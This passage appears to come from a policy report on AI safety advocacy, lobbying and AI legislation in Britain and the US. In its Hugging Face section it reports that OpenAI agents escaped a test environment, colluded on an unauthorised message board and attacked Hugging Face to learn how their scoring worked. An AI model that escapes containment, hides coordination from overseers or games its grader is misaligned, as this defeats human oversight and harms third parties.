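Sobel had meanwhile introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. This request went much further than the original statement, so some politicians were clearly willing to go beyond binding regulation. But the government said a ban was not the right approach. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, and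 Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would get little further than its second reading. Parliament had scheduled that reading, the first full debate on the bill, for 13 November.

ControlAI's supporters are mostly backbenchers, while ministers decide what the government will back. Official records show that between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the AI industry or its supporters, compared with about one with ControlAI. MPs' signatures can still move a government when enough voters care. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign got 412 MPs to sign a motion on climate change, though signing commits an MP to very little. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, but by then about 200,000 people had written to their MPs. ControlAI's British subscribers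 had sent over 10,000 emails by May 2026.

Groups can also lose much of their support in an election. The Conservative Environment Network once had more than 130 MPs and was left with 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI is better protected against this because its supporters come from several parties.

### Speaking of extinction or of security

Advocates disagree about whether to tell legislators that AI could kill everyone. Green-Lowe thought they should. He argued that if a group poses as an ordinary security think tank, politicians have no reason to consult it in an AI emergency, since Washington has thousands of better-connected policy experts. If politicians realise the group is hiding its real concern, they won't trust it. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, also openly warns of extinction. His *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* argues that slowing development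 would do nothing to remove the threat. An advocate who talks only about cyberattacks would find it hard to explain why a ban is necessary.

A mainstream image has advantages beyond protecting a group from attacks by politicians. An aide can pass a memo about stolen AI models to a committee that already handles espionage, without defending a theory that sounds like science fiction. Presenting AI risk as a security problem may also get stronger action. Governments accept economic costs for national security that they would otherwise refuse, and they become less satisfied with voluntary promises, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026). But an official who sees AI as a contest with China may conclude that their own country should build it faster.

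ControlAI's results are the best evidence that being frank with politicians can work. When its staff first showed the statement to MPs and aides, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 politicians have since signed it. This doesn't show that frankness works better than caution, because nobody offered a milder statement to a similar group of politicians.

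The statement also combines the two approaches. Its second paragraph is about national and global security, and it attributes the warning about extinction to experts. García Martínez also attributes the warning to experts in meetings. If she said herself that AI could cause extinction, she would have to prove it, so she shows legislators the list of people who have said it. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records a similar mixture in a Lords debate. Lord Fairfax called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity, thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech, and quoted the head of MI5, the domestic security service.

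Experiments with the public give some support to speaking openly about extinction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people for *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. This answers one common objection, that talk of extinction distracts from present problems. However, participants were still more concerned about the present problems, and a legislator has more to lose than a survey respondent by sounding alarmist.

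Advocates don't fully control how politicians frame the subject. After the Hugging Face breach, the Republican senator Josh Hawley cited warnings about existential risk, while Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security". A group that can discuss both concerns honestly can work with either politician. It would have more trouble if it had spent years denying an interest in one of those concerns.

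### Distrust of the people asking

Some officials and journalists distrust the network behind AI safety advocacy more than they distrust its arguments. In October 2023, Politico's *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington* reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was using money from Open Philanthropy to pay the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said that people with ties to effective altruism were steering Congress's attention from present harms towards distant dangers. They also feared that the resulting rules, such as licences for advanced models, would protect leading AI companies with links to the same network.

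Horizon describes itself as non-partisan and says it takes no positions on policy. Congress has long relied on fellows paid by outside organisations, partly because its own budget for expert staff is small. These are fair answers to the charge that the fellows were following orders, but a funder can also influence policy by choosing people who already share its concerns and placing them where officials will ask for their advice. A company that pays for fellows could do the same, and in both cases the office should at least know who is paying.

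David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, made a harsher accusation in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers and that it preferred a national standard to separate state laws. He also pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements.

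The exemption makes it hard to see SB 53 as a plan to crush small competitors. Anthropic may still have had a commercial motive, since a company with a large safety team can meet disclosure rules more cheaply than a large rival without one. Sacks's accusation is still a problem even for advocates who take no money from Anthropic, because hostile legislators and officials can repeat it about anyone who warns of catastrophe.

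García Martínez sometimes meets a similar suspicion in Britain, where some parliamentarians suspect that technology executives exaggerate the dangers of AI to attract investors. She replies that independent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio give the same warnings, and that some employees were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares to speak out. This is a good defence of the warnings, but it doesn't explain who funds the advocate. Advocates would do well to volunteer who funds them at the first meeting. The Politico article was damaging largely because it presented the funding as something readers had not known about.

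The former CAIP staff member thought that press coverage had become much kinder by 2025, and that journalists who once portrayed groups like CAIP as naive or corrupt now treated them as defenders of the public interest. Having worked for CAIP, the staff member may not be impartial about this. But events soon gave legislators a reason to listen that didn't depend on trusting any advocate.

### What the Hugging Face breach changed

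The OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They found that more than 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, had exchanged over 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 later took part in the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how OpenAI's system for scoring them worked, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

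Legislators began by demanding information. Greg Casar, a Democratic representative, asked OpenAI for its internal logs by 24 August and received some of them a week later. He objected that supervised access for hand-picked investigators was no substitute for publishing the evidence. On 9 September Hawley, who led a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and accused it of letting the tests continue after it knew the agents were misbehaving. He cited the METR assessment, but it had not established when OpenAI found out. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. OpenAI referred the senators to the report it had already published, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*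 (2026).

On the day of Hawley's letter, before his investigation became public, OpenAI said it wanted to work with Congress on "mandatory national AI safety requirements". Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) describes the investigation as a mild concession to public anger and questions whether OpenAI will fully cooperate. The magazine has a stake in the matter because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Congress's record is a separate reason to doubt that the investigation will lead to much. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, and Congress did little in response.

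Legislators did write bills this time. The table shows the main federal proposals that followed the breach, none of which had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would check the models | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent), Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat) | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | All advanced AI development until safety rules exist, and superintelligence permanently |
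| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | The release of any advanced model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Dangerous models, though with no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Dangerous releases, and growth in capabilities that is too fast |

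The Sanders and Casar bill would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that officials would adjust each year. People who recklessly broke some of its rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the other three bills, partly because it could let officials forbid fully automated AI research. The act's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

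The breach wasn't the only cause of this activity. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. Coxon's warning can't explain Sobel's bill in Britain, because Sobel introduced it the same day, after the breach, and ControlAI's text was already ready. Some of the other proposals predated the breach. Sobel had suggested a power to shut down AI systems four months earlier, and Trahan's bill revised one she had written with a Republican. The breach seems to have made legislators more willing to listen to ideas that people had already prepared, much as Kingdon would have expected.

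It didn't make governments accept the most ambitious of those ideas. On 19 October the British government put forward its own amendment to the cybersecurity bill, to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* adds that consultation and further rules would follow. Ministers had turned down a kill switch, and the measure they chose is closer to the modest demands that have succeeded in American states. Burnham also gave his AI safety minister a seat at the Cabinet table, so someone can now raise the subject there.

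In Washington, the main obstacle is getting enough votes. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which blocks a vote by prolonging debate. The incoming Democrats have 56 seats, so if all of them agreed, they would need only four Republicans. But Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats won at least 259 House seats, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects that to be very hard for a strong bill, but he thinks narrower measures, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft or to report incidents to Congress, could attract enough Republicans.

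Legislators may respond more quickly to the next accident. Lau and colleagues report that a new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members from both parties, plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on what to do. Hawley will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take over the Senate in January, but they have signalled that they will also examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Advocates who want to influence either effort would do better to meet the staff now than to wait until the next emergency.

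## How AI companies influence legislation

AI companies want to be heard by the same legislators, and they have the money to keep trying. They also influence the people legislators rely on for advice, such as academics, journalists and former colleagues. To find out which of these routes matter most, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone who was working for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

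### The channels of influence

Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials discuss. For example, companies tell policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an AI arms race with China, which shifts the discussion from safety to national strength. A company can also publish its own safety rules early so that officials use them as a starting point. Some experts worried that policies such as Anthropic's would have this effect. California later required large developers to publish safety frameworks, but many safety advocates also wanted this, so it isn't clearly a victory for the industry alone.

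Thirteen interviews covered advocacy, meaning direct contact with officials at private dinners, meetings and briefings. One expert said that politicians practically have to meet lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Trade associations generally lobby against rules for general-purpose AI, so a company can publicly support regulation while funding an association that opposes it.

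Academic capture, which came up in ten interviews, occurs when companies influence what researchers study and whose work gets noticed. Universities rarely have enough computing power to study the largest models, so their researchers depend on companies that do. A company can also fund professors who already agree with it, so it need not pay anyone to change their mind. One AI ethics researcher recalled asking a group of strong critics of corporate influence at a conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had.

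Information management, in which a company chooses what outsiders learn, came up in nine interviews. OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, even though other developers were still releasing such details. Companies also pick flattering examples of responsible use to show officials.

Cultural capture through status came up in seven interviews. It happens when officials defer to people whose knowledge or prestige they admire. Some executives call outside experts out of date and claim that the people who actually build AI aren't afraid of it. Media capture came up in another seven interviews, for instance through sponsored articles and events co-hosted with news outlets, but some experts pointed out that parts of the press are very hostile to technology companies.

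People also move between government and industry, which political scientists call the revolving door. Cédric O, a former French minister with a reputation as a critic of big technology companies, joined the French developer Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped Mistral. Companies can also pay for technical staff in government offices, much as Open Philanthropy paid for Horizon's fellows. A former congressional aide thought that such expertise sometimes made an office less likely to choose the most extreme regulation, which might be due to industry influence or simply to a better understanding of the subject.

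### What interviews and press reports can establish

These counts show which channels experts noticed, but a channel can be easy to notice without being effective. The sample was small and not random, and the interviewer's list may have prompted some answers. Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had been captured, though many worried about the industry's influence. Capture requires both pressure from a company and a result that harms the public. The experts suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation, and people who disagree about the goal will also disagree about whether a law fell short of it.

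*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of industry influence, including lobbying, political donations, exaggerated claims about products and retaliation against whistleblowers. The team searched for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters articles published around international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The team found 249 instances in total, but none in 11 of the Reuters articles.

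The results depended heavily on who had chosen the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of those that researchers had shared but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. For the revolving door, the figures were 24 and 5 per cent. The Reuters articles are a better guide to ordinary coverage, because the researchers had collected theirs as examples of capture. But Reuters can report only what its journalists discover, and copyright lawsuits are usually easier to discover than private dinners. This may help explain why companies ignoring or misreading existing laws turned up so often.

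The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion. Some categories also make it hard for a company to complain without adding to the count. "Playing victim", for example, covers public complaints about unfair rules, so a company could be counted for objecting to a rule that really is unfair.

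Birhane and colleagues say their results cannot show whether industry pressure changed any law. Showing that would require knowing what officials would have done without the pressure. Interviews and press reports can show that a practice exists and how it works, which is enough to justify a disclosure rule or a closer look at a particular bill, but they can't rank the channels of influence by their effects.

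### What the companies spend on lobbying

AI companies influence legislation partly by lobbying. Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report their spending every quarter and list the subjects they raised. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million between July and September 2026, the most of any large technology company. The chip designer Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Those were records for all three. The watchdog POGO's report *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* gives their combined spending as about $7.5 million, but the three reported figures add up to $5.79 million.

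Most of the growth has come from companies new to federal lobbying. In the same quarter of 2023, Meta spent $5.1 million and Anthropic at least $50,000, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Meta's spending has risen by about 16 per cent in three years, while Anthropic's has grown roughly fortyfold. Anthropic now spends about as much on federal lobbying in three months as CAIP spent in total over two years.

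Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the second quarter of 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid 111 lobbyists and Meta paid 86, according to Issue One's *lobbying disclosures reveal big tech spends more than 226000 per day*. A company with that many lobbyists can follow a bill through every committee, while a small advocacy group has to choose one or two.

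The totals don't show how much was spent opposing regulation, because companies report the subjects they discussed but not the side they took. OpenAI's subjects included safety oversight, copyright, and antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Green-Lowe complained in 2025 that nobody was working on an antitrust waiver for safety agreements, but at least one developer is now lobbying on something similar. Companies also lobby for government support. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks they have put as much effort into this as into preventing rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). The totals also exclude advertising, research grants, state lobbying and election spending.

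### How often money wins

A policy that follows lobbying may not have resulted from it, since companies tend to lobby where they expect officials to listen. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* describes federal support for data centres and the return of advanced chip sales to China as rewards for the biggest spenders, but the Trump administration had its own reasons to want data centres.

The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues made a more systematic attempt in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They identified 98 issues by asking randomly chosen Washington lobbyists what they had been working on, interviewed more than 300 people on the various sides, and followed each issue for up to four years. By the end, policy had not changed on about six in ten of the issues. When it did change, it usually changed substantially.

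The side that spent more on lobbying won only slightly more than half the time. One reason is that wealthy groups often oppose each other or share a side with poor ones. Support from senior officials predicted success much better than spending did. Defenders of existing policy also had an advantage, because they could win by blocking a proposal at any one stage, while its supporters had to get it through every stage.

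Money can still affect policy. Wealthy groups won many of the past contests that shaped existing policy, so a study of attempts to change that policy starts after much of their influence has taken effect. It also leaves out issues that no lobbyist was working on because nobody could afford to raise them.

In a 2016 study of federal energy bills, the economist Karam Kang estimated that lobbying changed a bill's chance of passing very little, yet earned companies an average return of more than 130 per cent. Small effects can therefore justify large budgets. Suppose a rule would cost an AI company $5 billion, and $2 million of lobbying makes the rule a tenth of a percentage point less likely. The lobbying saves the company $5 million on average, so it is worth paying for, although no outside observer could detect the difference.

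The tendency to leave policy unchanged helps AI companies where no law exists, as in most of the country in 2024, but hinders them when they want Congress to abolish laws that states have already passed.

### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

A bill's successive drafts are better evidence of influence than spending totals, because outsiders can compare what a company asked for with what the legislature changed. California's SB 1047, which Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, led to the state laws now in force or about to take effect.

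SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and, in the final version, hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply.

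In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and in August he accepted many of its requests. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it said it wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules for frontier models belonged at the federal level and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, when a small model used for a sensitive task might be more dangerous.

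Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. The new law kept the safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but not the general duty to prevent harm or the shutdown requirement. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement shortly before the final vote. Before Newsom signed, OpenAI had asked him to let companies satisfy California by following federal or European rules. The law partly allows this by letting state officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's.

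New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Alex Bores, who later lost a race for Congress, was one of its two sponsors. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only after the legislature's leaders accepted amendments that made it similar to SB 53. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

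| Clause | What happened to it | Who wanted the change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| New state agency for frontier models | Dropped from SB 1047, August 2024 | Anthropic | An inexperienced agency might write rigid or unhelpful rules |
| Lawsuits over poor safety practices before any harm | Narrowed in SB 1047, August 2024 | Anthropic | Good practice is still developing, so the law should focus on results |
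| Criminal penalties for false safety statements | Became civil penalties in SB 1047, August 2024 | Start-up investors, including Y Combinator | Founders might go to prison for honest mistakes |
| Duty of care, shutdown ability and yearly audits | Fell with the veto of SB 1047, absent from SB 53 | Newsom, after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill | SB 1047 looked at a model's size and not at how people used it |
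| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Dropped from the RAISE Act | Hochul | New York and California should share one standard |
| Fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million | Cut to $1 million, then $3 million | Hochul | The same |

The table shows that duties to publish and report survived while duties to prevent harm did not, though it can't prove who caused this. Anthropic's requests in 2024 are the clearest case of a developer changing a bill's text, because its letter came before the amendments, which matched much of it. Industry's influence on the two governors is harder to judge. Both had heard from the industry, but prominent Democrats in Congress had also urged Newsom to veto, and a governor may sincerely want neighbouring states to have similar rules.

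The concessions to Anthropic also didn't save the bill. Wiener gave up the new agency and most early lawsuits, but the larger opponents kept fighting the bill. An advocate negotiating with one company should find out whether its support will bring votes or a signature before giving up a clause.

### The companies' case

AI companies complain most often about conflicting state rules. A developer trains one model for the whole country and can't easily release a different version in each state, so the strictest state can set the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there. State legislators introduce hundreds of AI bills a year. A company with customers in all fifty states has to follow every one that becomes law, and a definition that differs by a few words can mean a separate legal review.

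This argument is weaker against the three state laws on frontier models than against state AI laws in general. California and New York set different deadlines for incident reports, but a company can obey both by meeting the shorter one. Hochul's amendments removed many of the other differences. A real conflict would exist if one state required something that another prohibited. The argument is stronger for companies that sell products such as hiring software, because they face many more laws and have fewer lawyers.

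A separate objection is the cost to small firms, which pay nearly as much as large ones to write safety plans and file reports. A compliance team costing $2 million a year would take 0.4 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but 20 per cent from one that earns $10 million. SB 53 largely avoids this problem by exempting smaller companies from its main duties.

Small firms could still suffer indirectly if developers stopped releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download and adapt. Start-ups and universities rely on these models because they can't afford to train their own. A developer can't recall an open model once strangers have copied it, so a law that made the developer responsible for what they did with it might persuade the company to stop releasing such models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made this argument against SB 1047 in 2024. Wiener's August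 amendments partly addressed it by making anyone who spent at least $10 million adapting a model responsible for the result. The objection was strong against SB 1047's duty to prevent harm. It is much weaker against SB 53, because publishing a safety plan is no harder for an open model than for a closed one. People who fear that criminals will misuse open models may also think that fewer releases would be good.

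The companies' third argument is that government lacks the expertise to write good rules without them. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study largely accepted this. One described a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They mixed useful information with claims that suited their employer, and the committee had to separate the two. The same expert warned that companies like to argue about technical details, where they have better data than anyone else, and that officials who agree to debate at that level usually lose. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government and independent funding for outside experts, so that officials can keep listening to companies without depending on them.

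### Developers on opposite sides

AI companies take different positions on legislation. Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported SB 1047, while Meta and Google opposed it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. In 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. A few months later, when Congress considered barring states from enforcing those laws for ten years, Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed the ban as too blunt.

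Critics accuse companies that favour regulation of wanting to use it against competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers who act hastily out of sincere concern for safety may leave the public exposed to capture by the dominant firms. In Wei and colleagues' interviews, a former congressional aide thought that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that they would have little more to do while their rivals had to catch up. Anthropic's situation under SB 53 fits that description quite well, since the company had published a safety framework two years before the law required one.

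Only three of the experts discussed AI companies using policy to limit competition. One of them, an economist, thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered because training a model could cost a billion dollars, which already kept small companies out. The motive also matters less than it seems, because a self-interested company can support a good rule, as in the earlier example of two developers. The warning sign is a provision that helps the company without improving safety, such as an exemption that only it can use.

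### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit brought by Musk, who helped found it, to send subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence, to several non-profits that had criticised it. Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from becoming a more conventional business. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported in October that OpenAI had sent more of these subpoenas than people had first realised.

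Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, was one of the recipients. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home in August, while the bill was still before the legislature. OpenAI asked about any links between Encode and Musk, but it also requested private messages about SB 53. Calvin said Musk had not funded Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

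Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had itself entered the dispute by filing a brief supporting Musk's case. He thought this raised fair questions about who was funding the groups that opposed the company's restructuring, and said subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. OpenAI also denied opposing SB 53 and said it had only asked for the bill to fit with other rules.

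That explanation accounts for the questions about Musk's money. It is less convincing about the messages on SB 53, which had little to do with the restructuring. It also doesn't explain well why OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project, a tiny watchdog that had taken no part in the case. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that insurers afterwards refused to cover the group. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the affair didn't seem great.

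The subpoenas didn't stop Newsom from signing SB 53. They could still discourage other groups from criticising a developer, because answering a subpoena takes weeks of a lawyer's time and a group with five staff may not have a lawyer. Advocates who oppose a large company should arrange legal help and insurance before they need it, and assume that a court may read their messages.

### The fight over federal pre-emption

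A company that dislikes state laws can avoid fighting them one by one if Congress overrides them all. A federal law can set a floor that states may exceed, as with the minimum wage, or a ceiling that forbids them to go further. Developers that want a single national rule need a ceiling. The override could be narrow, covering only state rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models, or broad enough to include laws on deepfakes, hiring and children's chatbots.

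The first serious attempt to block state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years, with no federal standard to replace them. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, led the effort in the Senate. Budget bills need only a simple majority there, so this was the easiest route. Many Republicans still objected, including governors and senators from states with their own AI laws, such as Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

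In the autumn of 2025 Dean Ball and Anton Leicht, who both worried about AI, urged safety advocates to accept broad pre-emption in return for federal rules on frontier models. Leicht expected that as AI became a bigger political issue, worries about jobs and children would crowd out concern about catastrophic risks. He also expected the industry's new political spending to weaken the advocates further, so he thought they should make a deal while they still had something to offer.

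Shakeel Hashim argued against this in Transformer. He doubted that a deal could pass, because Democrats would demand exceptions for issues like child safety and each exception would lose Republican votes. He also thought that if safety advocates abandoned their allies, they would confirm the suspicion that they were close to the industry and have no allies left for the next fight. He preferred a much narrower deal, in which Congress would set federal rules on frontier safety and override only state laws on that subject.

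Cruz and the industry tried again that winter by asking for pre-emption to be included in the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws a few days later, but only Congress or a court can cancel a state law.

In 2026 the Great American AI Act offered federal rules on frontier models in exchange for limits on state regulation, but Americans for Responsible Innovation still thought this conceded too much. By July, AI companies had failed to persuade Congress to forbid state regulation despite record lobbying budgets, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*.

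Events since then have helped those who wanted to wait. The Hugging Face breach made catastrophic risk more prominent in Congress, contrary to Leicht's expectation, and Democrats won both houses in the midterms. With 44 Republicans in the new Senate, a pre-emption bill would need at least 16 Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster. Those Democrats will probably ask for binding federal rules, which Trump opposes and could veto. Unless one side concedes, the states will keep their laws.

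## What election spending on AI has bought

In August 2025, after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws, a group of technology investors and executives set out to change who sits in Congress. US law limits donations to candidates, but a super PAC, a type of political committee, can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it helps. By November 2026, two rival networks of super PACs had spent more than $100 million trying to elect people who shared their views on AI.

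### The method that crypto companies used first

The investors copied Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies funded in the 2024 elections. Fairshake built up an enormous fund, supported allies and potential allies in both parties, and punished candidates who wanted rules the industry disliked (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Its best-known target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost his seat.

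Fairshake spent about $200 million on those elections, according to a CNBC article that Rep. Lieu's office republished. Congress then passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reports that two new Democratic senators whom the industry had supported, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, voted for major crypto legislation.

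Brown might have lost anyway, because Trump won Ohio comfortably that year. But the method can work even if the money changes the result of very few races, as long as legislators believe they could lose their seats by opposing the industry. The advertisements don't have to be about the industry. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes advertisements funded by the AI industry in the Texas primaries that did not mention AI.

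### The two networks and their donors

Leading the Future began with about $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gives in a personal capacity. Josh Vlasto, a former adviser to Fairshake, helps lead it. The network says it opposes "policies that stifle innovation" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026), and it wants light federal rules that override state laws.

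Public First, a network that supports stricter rules, started a few months later to oppose it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, co-founded the network. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave $20 million to the linked non-profit, Public First Action. Carson told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to stop fearing that a "Death Star" would destroy them if they took an interest in AI policy.

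The table uses the results in Bloomberg's post-election account, which NDTV Profit carried.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

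These totals are higher than the $79 million that Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. That figure comes from a tracker that covers only House and Senate races, so it leaves out, for example, the $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. Public First also supplied its own total to Bloomberg.

### The fight over Alex Bores

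Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. Bores was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for an open seat in Manhattan, where the party's nominee is almost certain to win in November. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who got 39 per cent of the vote.

Estimates of the spending vary. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million in support of Bores, a larger sum because she includes other super PACs that favour AI safety. Sledge found $21.3 million from the two networks in federal filings, slightly less than Bloomberg's figures imply. On any of these counts, Bores's supporters spent far more than Leading the Future did.

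Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress but did not get an opponent of regulation elected instead. Lasher, who won, had also put his name to the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

The $8 million probably did not decide the race. Rogelberg notes that people expected Lasher to win, and that Michael Bloomberg, whose company owns the news service behind the figures above, had put $10 million into supporting him. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the group that campaigned for SB 53, thinks the attack helped Bores. He told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and came within a few thousand votes of winning. But Bores's friends were also paying for advertisements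 during that time, so the attack can't account for all of his rise.

Leading the Future lost some of its donors' support over the campaign. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among the network's funders, said through a spokesperson in October that he wouldn't give again.

### What the November results measure

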